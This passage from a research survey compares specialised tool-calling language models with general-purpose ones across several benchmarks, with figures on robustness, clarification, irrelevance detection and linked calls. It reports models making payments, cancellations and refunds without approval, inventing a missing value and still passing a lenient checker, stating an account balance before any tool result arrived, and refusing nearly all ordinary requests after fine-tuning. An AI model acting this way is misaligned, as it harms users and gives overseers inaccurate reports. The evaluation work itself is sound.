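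The scorer is also lenient, because it checks only the tool call. In the undisturbed version of the balance request, ToolRL's model makes the correct call and then tells the user that the balance is $1,000 before any result has come back. The scorer marks this as correct.

### Typing errors and misleading labels

The small drops for altered wording are averages over four kinds of change, of which only typing errors had a noticeable effect. Typing errors lowered most models' scores by 5 to 13 points. Rewording the tool and input descriptions barely changed scores, and rewording the requests usually lowered them by less than four points. Each figure has an interval of about ±9 points.

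That is far less than the 7 to 17.5 points that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found for reworded requests. The two studies used different models and different instructions for rewording. Zhou and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave names, places, numbers and dates alone, so "Florida" should not have become "FL". The smaller drop supports the view that strict matching caused most of the drop that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found.

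The test with typing errors may partly share that problem. The instructions also ruled out changes to proper nouns, but at least one disturbed request contains "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", and a model can't determine how the clinic spells those names. LoopTool-8B loses 13.1 points to typing errors, compared with 8.5 for Qwen3-8B and 7.5 for MUA-RL-8B. These differences are well within the margin of error, so they aren't evidence that specialised models handle typing errors worse.

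Misleading labels produce the largest drops, but two of the six kinds are questionable. In these two, the test program adds a copy of the right tool under a shortened name and accepts only the copy as correct. For example, a model asked for the capital of Brazil fails if it calls `country_info.capital`, because the expected tool is now `cou_info.cap`. The request doesn't mention cost or speed, so it is hard to see why a user would mind which tool the model called. No model scores above 22% on these two kinds.

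On the other four kinds, specialists at 8 and 14 billion parameters do slightly better than their bases, by two to five points. At 32 billion parameters, however, the base model Qwen3-32B chooses correctly in 55% of these cases, compared with 38% for MUA-RL-32B and 37% for LoopTool-32B. o4-mini does best, with 58%. Most of the gap between Qwen3-32B and the two specialists comes from the items in which the user wants the fastest tool and those in which the wrong tool has a neutral name. Comparing advertised costs and times requires reading the tool descriptions carefully, and both specialists seem to have lost some of that ability in training. The same two training recipes did no such harm to the smaller models.

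### When the tool returns a damaged result

Zhou and colleagues replace a tool's result with an error, but never with a result that looks valid but is wrong or incomplete. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests how models handle such misleading results. All seven of its models are general-purpose, so it shows where tool calling is fragile but not whether specialised models do better or worse.

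They wrote 40 small tools that always return the same answer to the same call, and used 16 of them in the main test. In one task, the model must find a metro route from a hotel to an exhibition centre, and the correct result is a trip of 9 kilometres and 22 minutes. They disturbed 48 such tasks in 14 ways, each at a light, medium and heavy level. The seven models gave 15,456 answers in total, including those for the undisturbed tasks.

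The disturbances again fall into four groups. The first changes the names and descriptions of the tools, and the second makes the request vague, distracting or contradictory. The third removes parts of the tool's result, inserts out-of-date values or adds competing answers. The fourth disrupts the running of the tool, for example by making a service unavailable or having it return only part of its answer.

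Zheng and colleagues define robustness as the share of disturbed tasks that a model gets right, averaged over the four groups. A higher robustness figure is better, while a larger drop is worse. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean | Tool descriptions | Requests | Results | Running the tool | Overall robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
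| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 92.6 | 80.9 | 51.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100.0 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 38.0 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 90.0 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 63.7 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.7 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 31.9 | 61.6 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

Average success falls from 97.9% on undisturbed tasks to 86.9% under light disturbance, 72.4% under medium and 49.1% under heavy. Three models get every undisturbed task right, but their overall robustness ranges from 70.6% to 76.6%, so a perfect score on undisturbed tasks is a poor guide to how well a model handles disturbance.

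Every model does worst when tool results are damaged, averaging 45.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's figure slightly exaggerates its weakness, because it got only 75% right on the undisturbed versions of the same tasks. A model given a damaged result usually has to detect that something is missing or doubtful and work out the answer from what remains. This is much harder for the models than choosing a tool with an unfamiliar name.

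The most damaging single disturbance is removing evidence from the tool result, which leaves an average success rate of only 14.2%. Some of these tasks may be impossible. A human checker tried to recover the answer from 60 of the damaged results and succeeded at least partly in all of the light cases, 70% of the medium ones and 35% of the heavy ones. The checker's overall rate was 68%, compared with 27.8% for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting partial recoveries favours the human, but impossible tasks still can't account for all of the failures.

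AgentRobustBench rewards a retry after every error in running a tool. Here, the model has to judge whether the call succeeded, what kind of failure occurred, whether to retry, and which final result to keep. A timeout may justify another attempt, but a denied permission usually doesn't. The models judge correctly whether to retry in 94.9% of cases and pick the right final result in 73.8%. They are mostly newer and stronger than the models in AgentRobustBench, but their skill at this judgement is another reason to doubt how that benchmark scores retries.

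Disturbances may also occur together in real use. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs, such as a request with contradictory instructions followed by a result with competing answers. At the medium level, the models succeeded in 44.8% of cases when they faced both disturbances, compared with 62.1% when they faced only the harder one in each pair. At the heavy level, they succeeded in 20.0% of cases with both and 29.2% with only the harder one.

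## Do specialised models know when not to call a tool?

A correctly formed tool call is still a mistake if the model should have declined, asked a question or waited for approval. Specialised models ask for missing information less often than most general-purpose models, and training a model to call tools can make it worse at declining when no tool fits. Hardly any model of either kind asks for approval before a risky action unless its instructions require it.

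### Three reasons to hold back

Sometimes no available tool does what the user wants. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, describe a request for an external rate of return when the closest tool computes the internal rate, which is a different figure. Their model called that tool instead of declining.

A request may match an available tool but lack a required argument. In an example from *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user says "fill up my car" to an assistant whose refuelling tool needs an amount. Qwen3-8B correctly asks how many litres.

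The model may also have the right tool and every argument but still need the user's approval. If a shopping assistant's order tool takes payment immediately, the assistant should state the item and price and wait for the user to confirm.

### Missing details in WildToolBench

On the WildToolBench tasks that need a clarifying question, the four specialised models in the main comparison average 29.0%, compared with 39.8% for the five open general models and 42.0% for the seven closed ones.

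The groups overlap, though. Across all 57 models, the best specialist, xLAM-2-32B, scores 38.7%, higher than the general models DeepSeek-V3 (33.6%), GPT-5 (31.6%) and Doubao-1.5 (9.4%). Size may account for part of the gap between the groups, since the specialist Hammer2.1-7B (30.5%) does about as well as the general Qwen2.5-7B (28.9%).

Yu and colleagues also sorted each model's errors by type. They report each type as a share of the model's errors. The table also shows each type as a share of all 1,024 tasks, which gives its error rate. All figures are percentages.

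| Model | Type | Clarification accuracy | Wrong tool or missing information: of errors | Of all tasks | Refusal: of errors | Of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70B | Specialised | 28.9 | 30.7 | 15.7 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Watt-8B | Specialised | 22.7 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| ToolACE2-8B | Specialised | 34.0 | 28.6 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | Specialised | 30.5 | 15.8 | 8.4 | 38.2 | 20.3 |
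| Doubao-1.6-Thinking | General | 18.8 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Grok-4 | General | 33.6 | 24.1 | 12.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | General | 39.5 | 21.6 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 46.9 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 33.9 | 14.8 |

Wrong-tool or missing-information errors make up 31.0% of the errors of both Watt-8B and Doubao-1.6-Thinking, but Doubao makes this kind of mistake on more tasks because it makes more errors overall.

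Yu and colleagues take the high shares for xLAM-2-70B and Watt-8B, both above 30%, as a sign that specialisation can make models brittle. But two general-purpose Doubao models are also above 30%, and Hammer2.1-7B, a specialised model, is at half that level. Hammer's most common error is refusing a task, as is Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so specialised models don't all fail in the same way. The category also combines choosing the wrong tool with calling a tool without a needed detail, so we can't tell from the shares how many of these errors were failures to ask for the missing detail.

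Another type of error, labelled "wrong refusal", seems to record cases where a model called a tool when none was needed, rather than needless refusals. Its counts match the number of no-tool tasks each model got wrong (90 for xLAM-2-70B and 13 for Hammer2.1-7B).

### How training can weaken irrelevance detection

BFCL's irrelevance items test whether a model can reject a tool that looks suitable but isn't, which WildToolBench's no-tool tasks don't test because they are mostly conversation. Kovalenko and Redchych used 240 of the BFCL items to compare Qwen3-4B with several versions they had fine-tuned for tool calling.

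Their training data combined about 6,000 solutions to tasks in a simulated office that had a calendar, email and a to-do list with 15,000 examples from public tool-calling datasets. They also tested the models in a simulated online shop whose tools never appeared in training. In the shop, they counted unapproved destructive calls, meaning payments, cancellations and refunds made without the user's approval.

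| Version of Qwen3-4B | Irrelevance items declined, of 240 | Accuracy on curated call requests | Unapproved destructive calls in 547 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 213 | 88.0% | 7 |
| All training data | 230 | 31.4% | 37 |
| Refusals filtered out | 180 | 84.8% | 24 |
| Filtered, plus tasks with the needed tool removed | 180 | 87.0% | 42 |
| Filtered, plus labels for risky tools | 180 | 85.5% | 19 |
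| Filtered, plus near-miss examples | 215 | 86.7% | 64 |

The version trained on all the data declined the most irrelevance items (requests that none of the supplied tools can handle), but only because it declined almost everything. It made no call on 374 of BFCL's 400 simple Python requests, usually replying that it had no access to the tool it had been given. Kovalenko and Redchych traced this to public training examples in which an assistant says its tools can't do what the user wants. Removing those examples restored most of the accuracy on ordinary requests, but irrelevance detection fell to 75.0%, below the base model's 88.8%.

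Every public example left after filtering contained a tool call. The office tasks included some requests that needed no tool, but none of the tools offered looked suitable for them. So the model was never trained on a case where a tool matched the topic but couldn't do the job, and it tended to call whichever tool was closest. For example, it called a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest.

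Adding training tasks with the needed tool removed from the list didn't help. On user-contributed irrelevance items, the version trained with these tasks scored 66.4%, against 74.4% for the version with only the filter. This is apparently because the tasks taught the model to decline when nothing on the list was suitable, whereas BFCL's irrelevance items always include a tool with a plausible name.

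Kovalenko and Redchych used near-miss examples to supply the missing cue for when not to call a tool. They took public requests and replaced the tools supplied with each one with one to three others on a similar topic. The base model declined 3,831 of 6,000 such requests, and 1,500 of these refusals became training examples. The resulting model declined about as many irrelevance items as the base model, although it remained 3.5 points behind on the user-contributed ones. Because the examples were the base model's own answers, they may mostly have preserved a judgement that the other training recipes had overwritten.

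In the online shop, however, unapproved destructive calls rose from 24 to 64. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that contrasting "decline" with "call" made the model better at choosing between the two but worse at the step in between, asking for approval.

Like Qwen3-4B, two other models got worse at irrelevance detection after training on the filtered data. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 81.2% to 35.4%, and Phi-4-mini fell from 87.5% to 73.8% if the scorer accepts the base model's unusual call formats. Falcon3-3B stayed at about 34%, a score that was already low and had little room to fall. All four models are small, and Kovalenko and Redchych trained each of these versions only once.

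### Passing a test without asking

Zhao and colleagues tested 26 existing models, nine of them specialised, on BFCL's multi-turn conversations. In one set of 200, a tool that the user needs is missing for one turn, so the model should say it can't do the task. In another 200, the user leaves out a required detail in one turn, so the model should ask for it. The next turn supplies the missing tool or detail.

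They classified every reply as a tool call, a question, a refusal or a request for confirmation, based on the form of the call and cue phrases in the text. Their metric, Gold Action Recall, is the share of conversations in which the model took the right kind of action at least once.

If a model's BFCL accuracy $A$ is higher than $G$, the share of conversations in which it takes the right kind of action, it must have passed at least $A - G$ of the conversations without taking that action. When the user's request is missing details, xLAM-2-70B has an accuracy of 74.5% but asks for them in only 8.5% of conversations, so it passed at least 66% of the conversations without asking.

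| Model | Type | Refused when a tool was missing | Accuracy | Asked when a detail was missing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70B | Specialised | 17.0% | 76.5% | 8.5% | 74.5% |
| xLAM-2-8B | Specialised | 10.0% | 73.5% | 19.5% | 65.5% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | Specialised | 12.5% | 30.5% | 39.0% | 30.5% |
| Watt-8B | Specialised | 22.5% | 42.5% | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | Specialised | 0.0% | 27.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
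| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 41.0% | 1.5% | 53.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 40.0% | 41.0% | 84.0% | 36.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | General | 3.5% | 42.0% | 76.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 65.5% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 66.5% | 45.5% | 85.0% | 39.5% |

A model can pass without asking for a missing detail because BFCL's checker skips turns where the reference answer contains no call. In one case, a model invented the value "my_token" for a missing detail, made the correct call once the real value arrived, and passed.

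Specialised and general-purpose models differ most in how often they request missing details. None of the nine specialised models does so in more than 39% of the conversations where a detail is missing, while 16 of the 17 general-purpose models do so in at least 44%. The exception is Doubao-Seed-1.8, at 24%. Refusal rates overlap much more. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-20b, for example, refuses less often than most of the specialised models.

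ToolACE-2-8B also refuses and asks less often than Llama 3.1 8B, the model it is based on, though it completes far more conversations. Within the xLAM-2 family, larger models aren't much better at refusing. All five sizes refuse in fewer than 20% of the missing-tool conversations, while accuracy rises from 35.0% for the smallest to 76.5% for the largest.

Models can fail to refuse in different ways. When a user wanted to buy shares and the order tool was missing, xLAM-2-8B looked up the account and the share price, then called the order tool anyway. It ordered again when the tool came back. In another conversation, the refuelling tool was missing, and Qwen3-8B skipped that step without saying so and started the engine. Both count as failures to refuse, but a duplicate share order could do more harm than a skipped step.

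Zhao and colleagues audited 78 cases in which xLAM-2-8B should have refused but didn't, and report that it called the missing tool in 92.3% of them. Both raters were copies of Claude Opus 4.7, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people would be.

Some specialised models do ask questions in other settings. On τ²-bench, in which a model serves simulated airline and shop customers, xLAM-2-8B asked a question in all 36 tasks that needed one, while Hammer2.1-7B did so in only six.

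### BFCL's silent user

*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), by the same two researchers as the near-miss study, examines what else BFCL's multi-turn checker fails to detect. A model passes a turn if its calls leave the simulated service in the same visible state as the reference calls would, and if the results of its calls include those of the reference calls. Extra calls that leave that state unchanged don't affect whether the model passes, so it can delete a file and recreate it without penalty.

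The user's messages are also fixed in advance. If a model responds with "Shall I cancel the flight?" instead of making the call, it gets no reply and fails the turn. In BFCL's basic multi-turn category, 322 of the 734 turns require a destructive call, and the reference answers never include a request for confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych say that one of their models lost about 1.5 points of multi-turn accuracy because it was trained to confirm before such calls.

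They rescored existing BFCL runs to account for the calls' effects. They labelled 24 of BFCL's 128 functions as destructive because these delete data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. Under the new score, a conversation also fails if the model makes a destructive call that isn't in the reference, or repeats an action such as posting a message. The table covers all 800 multi-turn conversations.

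| Model | Type | Official accuracy | Accuracy with the added rules | Extra destructive calls | Turns with a question instead of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8B | Specialised | 70.1% | 53.6% | 293 | 26 |
| xLAM-2-3B | Specialised | 58.1% | 48.4% | 241 | 14 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | Specialised | 21.2% | 19.2% | 367 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 41.4% | 36.1% | 256 | 260 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | General | 49.1% | 43.9% | 201 | 143 |

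The two xLAM models asked questions only in the conversations with a missing detail, and Hammer2.1-7B never asked any. xLAM-2-8B has the highest official score of the 13 models tested, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 64.9%. With the added rules, Sonnet leads xLAM-2-8B by 59.1% to 53.6%. But the order of the 11 open models barely changes, so the extra rules mostly affect the size of the gaps between them.

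Whether a function is destructive is partly a matter of judgement. The two researchers and two Claude models labelled the functions, and a function counted as destructive if at least one of them labelled it that way. The choice of threshold considerably changes the number of extra destructive calls but hardly affects the ranking.

### Clarification is not permission

Kovalenko and Redchych then replaced BFCL's silent user with a scripted one who can say yes, say no or repeat the request. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, a statistically significant gain. The two xLAM models and Hammer2.1-7B almost never asked questions, so they received at most three answers each in 800 conversations, and their scores didn't change significantly. Qwen3-8B received 122 answers, but its accuracy didn't improve. The user said yes to it 38 times, and after 15 of those it made no call.

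Haiku improved by asking clarifying questions rather than seeking permission. Only 3.8% of its destructive calls followed a yes from the user in the same turn, compared with 1.2% for Sonnet, which the researchers tested only on the basic category, and between 0% and 1.4% for the other seven models, general and specialised alike. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, Haiku completed six with every such call approved, xLAM-2-8B completed one, and the other six models that ran the full test completed none.

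Some of this behaviour is reasonable. In BFCL the user has usually just asked for the action, and many people would find it tiresome to approve a message they had told the assistant to send.

Models vary widely in how often they obtain the user's consent when their instructions require it. τ²-bench's written policy requires consent before every change to the database, although the benchmark's score doesn't measure compliance. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether models complied. The five closed general models obtained consent before 89% to 100% of their changes. The open general model gpt-oss-20b did so before 92% of its changes in the airline tasks and 83% in the shop tasks. Two other open general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, did so before only 24% to 34% of theirs. The specialised model ToolACE-2-8B was similar, at 16% in the airline tasks and 34% in the shop tasks.

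ToolACE-2-8B is the only specialist with a usable result. xLAM-2-8B and Hammer2.1-7B never changed the database, and their pass rates were identical in both settings. With a different simulated user, xLAM-2-8B passed 29.8% of the shop tasks instead of 5.3%, so its failure to make any changes may be due more to the set-up than to the model.

Telling a model which tools are risky isn't enough by itself. Kovalenko and Redchych added labels such as read-only or destructive to BFCL's tool descriptions but didn't tell the models to use them. The labels made no measurable difference to any of the eight models.

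## Do specialised models transfer to unfamiliar tools and linked calls?

Tool-call training usually helps a model use tools it has never seen, though the benefit varies a lot between benchmarks. On linked calls, where the result of one call goes into the next, most small specialised models score close to zero. Some much larger general models also do badly. An unfamiliar answer format accounts for part of these low scores.

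### What changes from one benchmark to another

Another benchmark might include the weather tool from the Tokyo example but name it `fetchWx` and its input `place`, so a model that has learned to look for "weather" and "location" would have to read the description. It might require the call as a line of Python, even though the model was trained to write JSON, a common text format for structured data. It might list a hundred tools instead of three. Or the user might ask for the weather in the capital of Japan, so the model would have to look up the capital with one tool and pass the answer to another.

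Benchmarks usually differ in several of these ways at once, so a low score doesn't by itself show which change caused it.

### Names the model has seen before

*Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the Hammer paper, reports that specialised models' rankings changed from one benchmark to the next. Of three models, xLAM-7B scored highest on BFCL (79.4%, against 79.1% for Gorilla's model and 76.6% for Granite-20B) and led on API-Bank and ToolAlpaca. But it was 14 to 16 points behind the other two on Seal-Tools and 11 to 18 points behind on NexusRaven, which gave it the lowest average of the three.

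They blame both the misleading function and parameter names described in the first section and differences in naming style. A model trained on names like `max_value` may be less confident when a benchmark uses `maxValue`.

The table gives their results outside BFCL for two base models and the specialised models trained from them, with GPT-4 for comparison. The scores are F1, in per cent, and cover both the tool and its arguments. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the model's output that is in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference that is in the model's output.

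| Model | API-Bank, level 1 | API-Bank, level 2 | ToolAlpaca | Seal-Tools | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B (base) | 56.7 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 65.5 | 46.5 |
| xLAM-7B | 80.7 | 64.2 | 59.0 | 76.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2-7B (base) | 60.6 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-7B trained on xLAM's data | 83.4 | 66.1 | 58.2 | 91.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4 | 84.8 | 57.0 | 66.7 | 94.0 | 91.6 |

Both specialised models beat their base models on every benchmark, including the two where xLAM-7B looked weak. Specialisation raises the Qwen2 model's average score from 59.8% to 74.5%. These results are good evidence of transfer, although some of the gain may come from formatting.

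The table also complicates the explanation based on names. Lin and colleagues say that xLAM-7B was trained on the same 60,000 public examples as the Qwen2 model, and therefore on the same names, yet the Qwen2 model scored 14 points higher on Seal-Tools and 15 higher on NexusRaven. Their base models were already 12 and 17 points apart on those benchmarks, so much of xLAM-7B's weakness could come from its base model. However, a third model, built on DeepSeek-Coder-7B like xLAM-7B but given Hammer's training, which hides many of the names, scored 93.2% on Seal-Tools and 83.4% on NexusRaven. The weaker base model therefore didn't rule out high scores, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of names because Hammer's training also added 7,500 examples of irrelevant tools.

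The scrambled-names experiment from the first section is more direct evidence. Only the names changed, so format can't explain xLAM's sharp fall. But Lin and colleagues tested one 1.3-billion-parameter xLAM model on one benchmark, Seal-Tools, and compared it only with Hammer-1.5B. They didn't test a base model, so the experiment doesn't show that specialist training caused the reliance on names, and a general-purpose model might also do worse with random strings.

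### An earlier warning from Granite

Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM had found a similar unevenness in 2024. Their Granite-20B tied with Gorilla's 7-billion-parameter model on BFCL, at 84.7%. They then tested both on ToolLLM and RestGPT, where the score covers only function names. Granite averaged 74%. Gorilla's model averaged 44%, about the same as the general models Mistral 7B (43%) and CodeGemma 7B (46%). The researchers point out that Gorilla's training data resembled BFCL's test questions, which could explain its higher score there. They had their own model to promote, but a drop to the level of general models fits that explanation well.

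The specialised model Granite beat the general models Command-R (66%) and Llama 3 70B (52%) on the same tests. On a different set of benchmarks that also scored arguments, Command-R was slightly ahead of Granite, by 88% to 87% on tool names and 62% to 59% on arguments.

Two other specialised models, Functionary-small and Hermes-2-Pro, scored zero on all three parts of ToolLLM, but averaged 73% and 71% for function names on the other set of benchmarks. A model that usually picks the right function on some benchmarks is unlikely to never pick it on others, so the zeros are probably there because the scorer couldn't parse the answers. Abdelaziz and colleagues don't discuss the zeros, but they did use the prompts that BFCL's code supplies for each model.

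### Choosing from a long list

Song, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing*, gave models the complete tool list for a business such as a bank or an airline. They say the lists hold over 100 tools, but their breakdown by industry shows 20 to 100. Of the 729 questions, 456 need one call, 188 need several independent calls, and 85 need calls that depend on earlier results.

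In one test the model only had to name the right tools in the right order, while in another it had to write the full calls. Song and colleagues also tried a two-step version, in which GPT-4o chose the tools and the model under test wrote the calls. The first three columns of figures are percentages.

| Model | Type | Right tools | Right full calls | Full calls, GPT-4o choosing tools | Stability |
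|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-7B | Specialised | 52.1 | 22.9 | 58.8 | 0.78 |
| Gorilla v2 7B | Specialised | 38.7 | 32.9 | 42.7 | not reported |
| NexusRaven 13B | Specialised | 17.9 | 12.4 | 55.1 | not reported |
| Nemotron-mini 4B | General | 48.8 | 4.7 | 13.3 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | General | 84.3 | 22.2 | 54.1 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | General | 88.2 | 18.1 | 59.5 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | General | 91.9 | 71.1 | not tested | 0.67 |

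(NexusRaven here is a model from the company behind the benchmark of that name.)

Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to xLAM-7B in size, named the right tools for 84.7% of the questions, 33 points more than xLAM. The gap could be due to xLAM's input limit of about 4,000 tokens. The longest inputs in four of the ten industries exceed 5,000 tokens, and those four supply 377 of the 729 questions, so part of the tool list may have been cut off for roughly half the test. If xLAM did as well as Llama on the other half and got some of the cut-off questions right by luck, it would score about what it did. Nemotron-mini, a general-purpose model with the same limit, scored slightly lower than xLAM. The limit is a real drawback for anyone with a hundred tools, but it isn't evidence that xLAM is bad at choosing among the tools it receives.

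NexusRaven can read 16,000 tokens, so truncation doesn't explain its score of 17.9%. When GPT-4o chooses the tools, the score for full calls rises by 43 points for NexusRaven and by 41 for Gemma 2 27B, which was already choosing well. Gemma also got 56.6% right when it chose its own tools first and wrote the calls afterwards, against 18.1% when it did both in one go. Splitting the job must therefore help in some way besides improving the choice of tools, perhaps by making the required layout easier to follow. So NexusRaven's gain doesn't by itself show that it chooses badly but writes calls well.

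The general models' low full-call scores are similarly suspect. Gemma's answers were valid JSON 98% of the time but had the expected structure only 23% of the time. On full calls, all three specialised models scored closer to the open general models or above them, with Gorilla's model scoring 32.9% and Llama 3.1 70B scoring 24.5%.

Gorilla's model has a clearer weakness with questions that need several independent calls. It got only one of the 188 right, and still only one when GPT-4o had chosen the tools, so having to pick from a long list wasn't the cause. It seems unable to answer one request with several calls in this layout, or at least not used to doing so.

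General models can also depend heavily on the format of the answer. Song and colleagues tested the effect of layout itself on four general models by switching between JSON and YAML, another text format for structured data. Llama 3.1 scored about 16% with the tool list in either format when it could answer in JSON, but 9% or less when it had to answer in YAML.

### Giving the same answer twice

The last column of the table measures whether a model gives the same answer when asked again. Song and colleagues ran each question five times. If the most common answer appears $a$ times in $n$ runs and the second most common $b$ times, the stability score is

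$$\frac{a-b}{n-b}.$$

Five identical answers score 1. A split of four to one scores $\frac{4-1}{5-1} = 0.75$, a split of three to two scores $\frac{1}{3}$, and a tie for first place scores 0.

xLAM-7B scored 0.78, well above Llama 3.1 8B (0.33) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.41) and also above GPT-4o, though below GPT-4o mini (0.86). A narrow training task may well make a model's output more uniform, but xLAM is the only specialised model with a score.

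The score also doesn't measure whether the repeated answer is right. Phi-3.5, a small general model, was the most stable at 0.91 but got no full calls right. Because the score compares cleaned-up text rather than meaning, a model that only changes the order of its arguments looks unstable.

### When one call feeds the next

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz et al., 2024) is the best-known test of linked calls. It has 1,861 problems, about three-quarters of them from school mathematics. In one, the model has to find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet wide. It must calculate the poster's area (11.56), halve it (5.78), divide by π (1.84) and take the square root (1.36), using a separate tool for each step.

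The model must plan all four calls before it sees any result, so it can't write 11.56 in the second call. It labels the first call `var_0` and refers to its result by that label:

`{"name": "divide", "arguments": {"arg_0": "$var_0.result$", "arg_1": 2}, "label": "var_1"}`

Beyond what ordinary calling requires, linked calls require the model to store each output as a variable, pick the right field from it and pass that field to the right argument of a later call, according to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026).

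Basu and colleagues score the answers in two main ways. Full accuracy is the share of problems where every function and argument in the sequence matches the reference. This is strict because the mathematics problems need five calls on average, and an error in any one of them fails the problem. Win rate is the share of problems where the calls run and produce the correct final answer. In the poster problem, a model that divided by π before halving would count as a win but fail on full accuracy.

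The table shows both as percentages, with one or three worked examples in the prompt. The GPT-5.4 figures come from *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from NESTFUL.

| Model | Type | Full accuracy, one example | Full accuracy, three | Win rate, one example | Win rate, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE-8B | Specialised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
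| xLAM-2-8b | Specialised | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| xLAM-7b | Specialised | 0 | 15 | 3 | 14 |
| Hammer2.1-7b | Specialised | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Hammer2.0-7b | Specialised | 7 | 22 | 16 | 25 |
| Granite-20B | Specialised | 2 | 21 | 5 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 6 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 3 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 9 | 29 | 43 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | General | 28 | 28 | 59 | 60 |
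| GPT-5.4 | General | 40 | 42 | 66 | 68 |

With one example, all four xLAM models of up to 8 billion parameters and both ToolACE models scored 0.00 on full accuracy after rounding, so each got at most nine of the 1,861 problems fully right. Jin and colleagues, who present a system called HEART that splits the work between several copies of Qwen3-8B, conclude that training on unlinked calls doesn't carry over to linked ones. Their figures for all 18 older models are identical to NESTFUL's and were evidently copied from it, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the result.

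Large general models also did poorly. DeepSeek-V3, with 685 billion parameters, reached 9%, and Llama 3.1 405B reached 3%. Hammer2.0-7b beat this Llama model on all four measures. DeepSeek-V3's 9% understates its ability, though, since its calls led to the right answer in 43% of problems.

### How much of the failure is format?

Basu and colleagues gave each model its usual prompt and read its answers in its own format, which removes one common source of unfairness. But as far as they know, none of the 18 open models, general or specialised, had trained on the labels, so the models had to learn that notation from the one or three examples they were given.

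Two more examples raised full accuracy from 0% to 15% for xLAM-7b, from 2% to 21% for Granite-20B and from 9% to 29% for DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that notation was a large part of the problem, since two examples can show a model how to write a label but can hardly teach it to plan five steps. GPT-4o, which handled the notation from the start, did not improve.

With one example, xLAM-8x22b, a larger specialised model, matched the whole reference in 12% of problems but won only 3%. A sequence identical to the reference should win every time, so the matching must ignore something the calls need to run, possibly the labels.

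ToolACE-8B, by contrast, still scored zero with three examples, while its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 16%. It also named the right functions less often, with an F1 score of 50% against Llama's 63%. Training removed or suppressed something the base model could do. This may have been the ability to plan several steps or to copy a new format from examples. Another possibility is that ToolACE-8B makes one call and waits for the result, which is sensible in ordinary use but scores zero here because every problem needs at least two calls.

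Basu and colleagues also ran a few models without the labels, using ReAct, in which the model makes one call, reads the result and then decides on the next. With no examples in the prompt, the win rate of Mixtral 8x22B, a general model, rose from 7% to 30%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 43% to 46%. Hammer2.0-7b's fell from 16% to 7%. This suggests that the labels weren't Hammer's only difficulty, though ReAct's own format may have been just as unfamiliar to it. ReAct also shows the model each result, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing the labels. The stronger models sometimes worked out a step themselves instead of calling the tool, which doesn't lower their win rate.

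Linking calls is certainly part of the difficulty. Given three examples, the four best models solved about 75% of problems with a single link, but far fewer with two or more. Both kinds of problem use the same notation, so a model that manages one link has learned it. Problems in which two results feed a third call were especially hard. Ranked by overall win rate, the four best models would include Hammer2.0-7b, so at least one small specialised model can probably handle a simple link.

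General-purpose models can get better at linked calls with better instructions. On CallNavi's linked questions, Song and colleagues told GPT-4o to start from the final call and work backwards to find what that call needed. Its accuracy on full calls rose from 38.8% to 72.9%. They didn't try this with a specialised model.

### Web search and memory

The newest part of BFCL tests long tasks with less exotic notation. The model has to search the web or store facts and retrieve them later. Jin and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

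| Model | Type | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
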